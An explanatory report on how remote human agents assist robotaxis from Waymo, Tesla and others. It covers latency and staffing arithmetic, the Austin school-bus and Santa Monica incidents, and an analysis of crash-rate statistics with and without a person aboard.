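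Crashes involving partial automation are hard to count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB called. NTSB knew of that crash only because a police officer had asked whether anyone there had experience with BlueCruise. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 and Tesla 2,439. Most of Tesla's reports began with a signal from the car, whereas the data Ford received from its cars did not include whether the airbags had deployed. The totals therefore partly reflect how well each company finds out about its crashes.

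One driver in the San Antonio file avoided the Honda. She was driving a Chevrolet with no cruise control, between 5 and 15 seconds ahead of the Ford, when she found the Honda stopped in her lane and moved to the right. Investigators interviewed her because she saw the crash in her mirror afterward and called the emergency services.

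## Remote helpers in company disclosures, trials and incidents

When a driverless robotaxi signals for help, the person who responds may be on another continent. Companies had told the public little about this work until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven of them.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, sent one of the replies. Its remote staff help a truck much as a dispatcher helps a human driver, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Markey's office published that letter with those from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which all work on driverless passenger cars.

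### From the car's question to its next movement

Motional described a typical request in its letter. A car reaches a pick-up area where the traffic controls are unusual. It stops and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with its view of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent looks through the outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach a clear outer lane. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if something has entered the new path.

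At Waymo, software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean. Others require the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Waymo also writes in its letter that a car may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, and that the car usually resolves the question before the agent answers.

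The car can also delay following an agent's advice. In a video Waymo mentions, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because it detects a cyclist who will soon cross that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The agent then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

Throughout such an exchange, the car's own software steers and brakes, whereas a remote driver would control the car's motion directly. Shi and colleagues also describe a proposed third category, remote intervention, for brief commands that override the car without driving it, such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn.

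According to Tesla's letter, its remote staff can give the car advice, change its path, restart its systems or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can drive it. The car must be almost stationary when they take control, and its software limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a firefighter or an employee to arrive. This is useful because emergency crews have often complained about stuck robotaxis.

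Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Using it could still count as remote driving under the definition that Shi and colleagues propose, depending on where the command enters the car's software.

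The table combines the letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way between the car and the remote worker.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Typical one-way delay | Worst delay | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not published | Not published | Texas and Pennsylvania |
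| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not published | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not published | Not published | Texas and California |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Not published | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
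| Zoox | No | Not published | 333 ms | United States |

### How often do the cars need help?

Markey asked the seven companies how often their cars used remote help and how often that help changed what a car was going to do, but none would give a figure.

May Mobility replied that its rate was changing quickly and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its cars, since the cars resolve the vast majority without an answer.

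Waymo's second argument is partly fair. A cautious car that often checks with a person could be safer than one that rarely does, and a question about litter on the back seat should not count the same as one about a closed lane. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude both the questions about litter and those the cars resolved themselves.

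Motional came closest to answering whether cars need less remote help over time. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This shows that its cars got better at passing obstacles relative to whatever else they needed help with, but the total number of interactions could still have risen.

Waymo's staffing gives a loose upper limit on how many answers its agents can provide. The company had about 70 agents on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and agents worked without pauses, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars were making 400,000 paid trips and driving about 4 million miles a week, so the limit is about 3.5 answers per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. The true figure is probably much lower, since agents also take breaks and deal with collisions.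 Whether a car needs help on every trip or only once a week can't be determined from these figures alone.

In a footnote to the original questions, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed to an apparent discrepancy. An anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, yet Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving, in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two figures may count different things, since an agent can answer a question while the car keeps driving itself, without any switch to manual driving.

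### Who answers

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The other companies told Markey their remote staff are all in the US. According to Waymo (2026), the total of 70 includes its Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services and works only in the US. The figure dates from February, when Waymo had just over 3,000 cars, and may have changed as the fleet has grown.

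Markey's office objects that the overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones, and that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains them on local American rules, tests their English and checks their driving records. Markey is a Democrat, but a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, also asked the Department of Transportation to investigate the Philippine centres, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

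A remote agent's foreign licence matters more when a question depends on local law, such as whether a driver may cross a double yellow line to pass a parked van. An agent who learned that law in a classroom may be slower or less certain than one who has driven under it for years. The licence matters less for questions anyone can answer, such as whether a car is empty.

The letters also describe working conditions. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with lunch and other breaks. Both companies restrict personal phones in the work area. These agents don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, as a safety operator does, so they may suffer less from the vigilance decrement. But each request puts them into a scene they have not been following, and they have to understand it within seconds.

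Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long a request takes to resolve. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a lane, but it could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly. Waymo says it withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the training and procedures in Waymo's programme and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. Waymo has not published how often its agents give a wrong answer.

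### What a delay of 300 milliseconds does

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the cameras recorded it. The car has moved since then:

Distance travelled = speed × delay

At 10 mph: 4.5 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 1.3 m

At 30 mph: 13.4 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 4 m

The command to brake then takes time to travel back. Suppose the delay is 300 milliseconds each way and a remote driver takes one second to react to an obstacle. At 10 mph, the car travels 4.5 metres during the reaction, 2.7 metres during the two delays and 1.7 metres while braking firmly. The total is nearly 9 metres, compared with about 6 metres for a driver in the car with the same reaction time. The delays add more distance than the braking, which is a good reason for a low speed limit.

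The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Typical delays in the table range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and each company has in effect chosen its own limit. Tesla, the only company whose remote staff drive the cars, gave no figure.

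The other companies replied that delay matters much less when the car does the driving. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and all seven gave some version of this assurance. Waymo also compared its delay to the blink of an eye. The length of time is correct, but the comparison is not very informative, because a driver sees the current road again after a blink, while a remote worker's view stays a quarter of a second behind.

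For remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters more than network delay, so the extra tenth of a second to reach an agent in the Philippines makes little difference. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 35 centimetres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, but 14 metres in the ten seconds an agent might take to study the picture and reply. The car's last check before it moves therefore has to catch changes on that larger scale.

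If the connection fails, the cars should reach a safe stop on their own. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull off the motorway if nobody answers. Markey's office notes that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without advice. That may be hardest for a car that called for help because it was in a confusing place.

### When thousands of cars ask at once

Waymo treats the number of cars per agent as confidential, but its letter gives a fleet of just over 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer if some cars were charging or under repair.

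Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask:

Agents needed = number of cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each of 3,000 cars asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, 25 agents would be busy on average. Seventy agents could comfortably handle ordinary changes in demand. The frequencies and durations here and below are invented.

The calculation works only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm this first. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

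Suppose 3,000 requests arrive within ten minutes. An agent who spends 30 seconds on each can clear 20 in that time, so 70 agents clear 1,400 and leave 1,600 cars waiting. Even if no more requests come in, the queue takes about 11 more minutes to clear. Answering everyone within the ten minutes would take 150 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

Waymo's four operations centres can take over one another's work if one fails, but a surge in requests occupies the staff at all four. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and says it will call in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Taking cars off the road is probably more dependable, since calling in staff takes time and the queue grows within minutes.

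The cars could also send fewer requests. If 80% of the 3,000 proceeded without confirmation, the agents would have only 600 requests and could clear them in under five minutes. But Waymo presumably had its cars request confirmation because it considered a dark junction risky, and dropping the check would remove a safeguard when other drivers are improvising too.

### The wrong "No" in Austin

A remote helper can answer promptly and still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

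NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, as Texas law requires. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".

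The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection is likely, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the typical delay to Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, much less time than a bus takes to load. The agent may have misread the picture or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading.

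The case shows a weakness in the companies' assurance that a car will reject bad advice. The car can check advice only against things it already detects reliably. If an agent suggests driving into a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But the Waymo in Austin requested help with the signals because its software could not resolve the question itself, and a wrong answer doesn't put an obstacle in the car's path for the sensors to detect.

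It could still give the answer less weight. Suppose the software had calculated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that they were active would be:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high for a car to pass a bus with children around it. If a second agent independently answered "No" as well, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture could make the same mistake, and asking twice doubles the work. A simpler rule would be to wait until the bus folds in its arms, which would delay the car by perhaps a minute.

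### The recall before it and the query after it

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since the previous autumn, at first for a different reason, which the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

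Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations from that period and no collisions. It filed the recall in December.

On 3 December, less than six weeks before the agent in Novi answered "No", NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including how a car or an agent decides that the car may proceed. The agency also requested video of any remote help given in such incidents.

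The November update stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus. In Austin in January, the car did wait, until a person's answer led it to proceed. The update could therefore have worked as Waymo intended without preventing that incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which counts 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) had already reported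 a higher Austin total, 20, in early January.

NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents or how many involved a remote agent. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

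### After a collision

The centre in Novi also handled a more serious incident eleven days after the one in Austin. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road from between two vehicles in a queue. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The car did not move off until a person had looked at the scene, which is close to what Koopman recommended after Cruise's car dragged a woman in San Francisco.

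After detecting a collision, a Waymo car may pull over before a remote agent responds. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to do so "with or without" an agent's confirmation. An agent can stop a car from moving over somebody on the ground only if the car waits for an answer and a camera shows the agent what is underneath.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote worker was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes them using Tesla's reports to the regulator.

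The first crash happened in July 2025, after a robotaxi would not move forward and the safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. In May 2026, a car in Houston was stuck at the end of a dead-end street. The remote driver took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The car had only minor damage and nobody was hurt.

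Delay alone doesn't explain the Houston crash. At 2 mph, a car travels less than 30 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A stump hidden in grass is hard to see on a screen however fast the connection is, and a person on the spot might have got out to look. Delay could have contributed more to the other two crashes, where the cars were travelling more than a metre every 300 milliseconds, but Tesla has not published the delay for any of the three. The 10 mph limit probably kept the damage low in all of them.

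In the first two crashes, the safety monitor was behind the wheel and there were no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek mentions the monitors but not where they sat, so their position is less certain than the speeds. If Engadget is right, the monitor had a brake pedal and a direct view of the fence while a colleague drove the car from an office. The monitor could have braked or driven the car out instead. One explanation is that each relied on the other, which is the danger Lipson and Kurman see whenever two parties share a critical task.

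Crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well. Electrek sees a pattern in the fact that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but remote drivers may have freed hundreds of other cars without damage.

By the summer of 2026, Tesla had filed 22 separate crash reports about its automated cars, and three of them (14%) involved remote driving. Remote drivers move cars only short distances at low speed, so they probably cover well under 1% of the fleet's miles. If so, they crash far more often per mile than the software does. This comparison is partly unfair to them, because they take over only when the software is already stuck, often in a tight space. Tesla has not published how many of these rescues ended without a crash, which one would need to know to judge whether remote driving is a good way to get cars out of such places.

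## Fleet records of crashes with and without a person aboard

To find out whether a person aboard makes an automated car safer, researchers would compare crashes per mile with and without that person. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the federal government, but most do not disclose how many miles their cars drive.

### Who must report what

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required the companies it names to report certain crashes in which the car's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

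For a Level 2 car, the company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For a car with an automated driving system, it must also report any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of these automated cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit the other vehicle. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

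According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the crash data are not a representative sample, because some companies find out about far more of their crashes than others. The counts are also not adjusted for distance driven.

In May, NHTSA decided not to start collecting mileage under the order. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that collecting mileage would add to the reporting burden. It can still request mileage when it investigates a company.

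### Why disengagements do not rank safety

California has required companies that test automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements. Ranking the companies by miles per disengagement mostly compares how they test. Suppose two companies each drive identical cars 100,000 miles on the same roads. One tells its safety operators to step in at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells them to wait, and they step in 10 times. The second company records five times as many miles per disengagement, although its operators are taking more risk.

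A company can also improve its disengagement figure by testing on easier streets. The count can leave out answers that remote agents give the car. Once nobody is aboard, there is no safety operator to disengage the system.

The mileage is useful only alongside a count of crashes over the same miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 23.4 million automated miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024 and calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But according to the paper, its incidents include near misses and software faults, and some happened outside California.

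The 2.1 figure has another problem. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company counts only its own car. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate should be compared with the second number, because the first makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

### Waymo's driverless miles

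Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares how many crashes these cars had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The crash counts in the table follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact.

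| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Even the unfavourable ends of these intervals are large reductions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the intervals cover only random variation, so an unfair comparison could still explain the reductions.

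To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses police crash records from the counties where its cars drive, limits them to passenger vehicles, and leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags are not corrected this way.

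Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most recent journal comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The larger data set gives almost the same reductions, which suggests that the cars did not become less safe as the service grew.

Insurance claims provide a way to check crash rates without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

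### An outside count

IIHS, the research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers removed duplicates from the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. Using the companies' descriptions, they excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

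They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. The study also doesn't establish that Waymos are safer for cyclists. They had three such crashes involving cyclists, slightly more than expected, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many.

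In San Francisco, Waymo's results depend heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark also covers Oakland and other surrounding cities, and it doesn't correct for unreported crashes or for where the robotaxis drive most. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes by its own benchmark and 76% fewer by theirs, so the existence of a reduction is more certain than its size.

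### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues partly agree. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car is safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. That is a good reason to use the average, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want to know how the Waymo compares with careful drivers.

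Another problem is that in 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo to be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured the effect of empty cars across several companies. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers but only 28% of driverless ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a strong reply, but occupied and empty cars may travel at different times and on different routes.

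Jang also found that the federal data can be misleading. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor guide to damage, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

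Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits a lorry, the crash isn't counted against Waymo. Police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, so Waymo considers it unfair to count these crashes only for its own cars. But driverless cars may cause more of these crashes than people do, for instance by stopping in odd places, and that difference wouldn't show up in the comparison.

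Many of the cars' failures, such as holding up an ambulance or passing a loading school bus, aren't crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher quoted by Maxwell, sees robotaxis as replacing one set of transport problems with another. The comparison also leaves out the motorway closures that led to the autumn recall, because it covers only ordinary streets.

The cars in all these studies could call a remote agent, so the results reflect the software and the agents together. They show that a car can do well without anyone at the wheel, but not how well it would do without any human help.

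### Test cars with a driver aboard

Waymos with safety operators had 25 police-reportable crashes, but IIHS could not calculate their crash rate because the company publishes only its driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't have to reveal either figure.

The crash reports contain a hint of what the operators contribute. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected from all companies, the automated car struck the other party in 4 of 53 police-reportable crashes (8%) with a driver aboard, and in 17 of 105 (16%) without one. An operator who brakes in time would produce this pattern, since braking can keep the car from hitting something but does little to stop others from hitting it.

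However, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The two groups also differ in company, city and software. A lower share of one kind of crash could also mean more crashes of another kind, if operators who brake suddenly are hit from behind.

### Tesla's robotaxis before and after January 2026

Tesla seems to offer a more direct comparison. It launched its Austin robotaxis in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst writing as Motorhead (2026) counts 19 crashes with a monitor aboard and 24 without among those Tesla reported to NHTSA through September. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles.

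Most of the crashes in the first number can be traced to individual reports. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists the crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor aboard. In six, the Tesla was stationary when someone hit it. In eight, it struck something that wasn't moving, such as a chain, a kerb or a parked tow truck, and a remote driver was steering in two of those. The monitors did not prevent these collisions, but most were at very low speed.

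For the mileage with monitors, Fortune (2026) gives about 800,000 miles and 14 crashes by mid-January. The rates are then:

With monitors: 14 / 0.8 million miles = 17.5 crashes per million miles

Without monitors: 24 / 2 million miles = 12 crashes per million miles

The crash rate appears to have fallen when the monitors left, but there were so few crashes that there may be no difference. The rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29 with monitors and from about 8 to 18 without them.

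Even a clear difference in crash rates would not show the monitors' effect, because Tesla changed much else at the same time. In March, only one car at a time ran without a monitor, in a small part of Austin (Electrek, 2026). By June, Electrek later reported, 14 of the 31 cars active in several cities ran without one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the fleet at 1,000 by October, including the new Cybercab. Tesla also updated its software over this period. And a company will naturally remove monitors first where it expects the fewest problems, which makes the driverless crash rate look better.

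Electrek argued in March that the monitors were presumably preventing crashes, so the software alone must be worse than the crash record suggests. That inference is reasonable if the software and roads are the same. But it doesn't establish how much worse the software is, and Electrek had earlier acknowledged that nobody outside Tesla knew how often the monitors prevented a crash.

The Cybercab's record shows how misleading raw crash counts can be. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) puts the total at eight in the car's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened on driverless duty, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Tesla put a driver in the car because those tests were risky, and the driver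 didn't make them more dangerous.

Monthly totals are also hard to interpret. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September, and considers this a deterioration. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, found that both crashes reported for one summer month involved other drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. A growing fleet will have more crashes of both kinds, so the trend means little without the miles driven each month. Late reports could also change recent totals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) after Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

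Comparisons between Tesla and Waymo have the same problem. In the autumn of 2025, Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. This comparison was unfair to Waymo in one respect, because most of its crashes came from the years when companies had to report almost any contact, whereas Tesla started its service after the reporting threshold had risen.

### Supervised driving in private cars

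The results for Waymo don't apply to Level 2 cars, which still rely on an attentive driver. Insurance claims could in principle show whether partial automation prevents crashes, but insurers usually know only whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. Cars with the system also tend to have automatic emergency braking, which prevents some crashes by itself.

The Waymo claims study allows a rough estimate of how newer cars perform with people driving them. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models, many of which had modern driver assistance. These reductions were slightly smaller than those against all cars, which implies that the recent models had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. Emergency braking, better brakes and more careful owners could explain the whole difference, so the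 figures are not evidence that partial automation reduces claims.

Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Fortune reports that Teslas using Autopilot had one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, while Teslas without it had one per 963,000 miles. The crash rate without Autopilot was more than six times higher, but drivers use Autopilot mostly where driving is easy.

An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can affect these comparisons. Suppose any Tesla crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles in towns, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot would average about one crash per 3 million miles and manual driving about one per 680,000. Autopilot would look more than four times as safe, even though it has no effect on the crash rate on either type of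 road.

Tesla has since published separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable Level 2 system, on motorways and on other roads, and claims that the system has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead objects that Tesla's methods understate crashes with the system on. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed among Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number of crashes grew faster than the miles driven. Harder roads may explain part of the increase, since the share of miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42%. At the crash rates in the example, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 12%.

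Tesla's figures measure the driver and the system together, so a crash that the driver prevents by braking does not appear in them. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn even about fatal crashes.

### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At 1.2, the number of deaths to expect in a given distance is:

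Expected deaths = 1.2 × miles / 100 million

If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−expected deaths), where e is about 2.718. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than this rate, its record must be one that a fleet at exactly 1.2 would have only 5% of the time. The chance of no deaths falls to 5% when the expected number is about 3:

Miles needed = 3 / 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million

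A fleet that drives 250 million miles without a death therefore barely passes the test. With one death, it needs about 395 million miles. To show a death rate at most half the human rate, it needs 500 million miles without a death.

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but it says it still has too few for a statistically reliable result on deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, and it measures people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the data used by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. About 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate than that.

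Tesla's 2 million driverless miles are less than 1% of the 250 million, so its record of deaths can't yet show whether removing its monitors was safe.

### Measuring the co-pilot's own contribution

Researchers would have to compare the same cars, running the same software on the same streets at the same hours, with and without a person aboard. Chen and Shladover came closer to this in 2024 by comparing supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos, driverless Cruises and Uber drivers within San Francisco. Studying one city removes some of the differences, but a company still decides which cars and trips get a supervisor.

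A company could remove that bias by assigning monitors at random to some of the cars it had already approved to drive alone. No one would then ride unsupervised in a car the company considered unready. But the monitors would have few errors to catch, so the result would not apply to less reliable cars, which need monitors most.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose cars without monitors have 12 crashes per million miles and a monitor prevents a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 18 million miles with monitors and another 18 million without. Serious crashes are much rarer, so detecting the same reduction in them would take far more miles.

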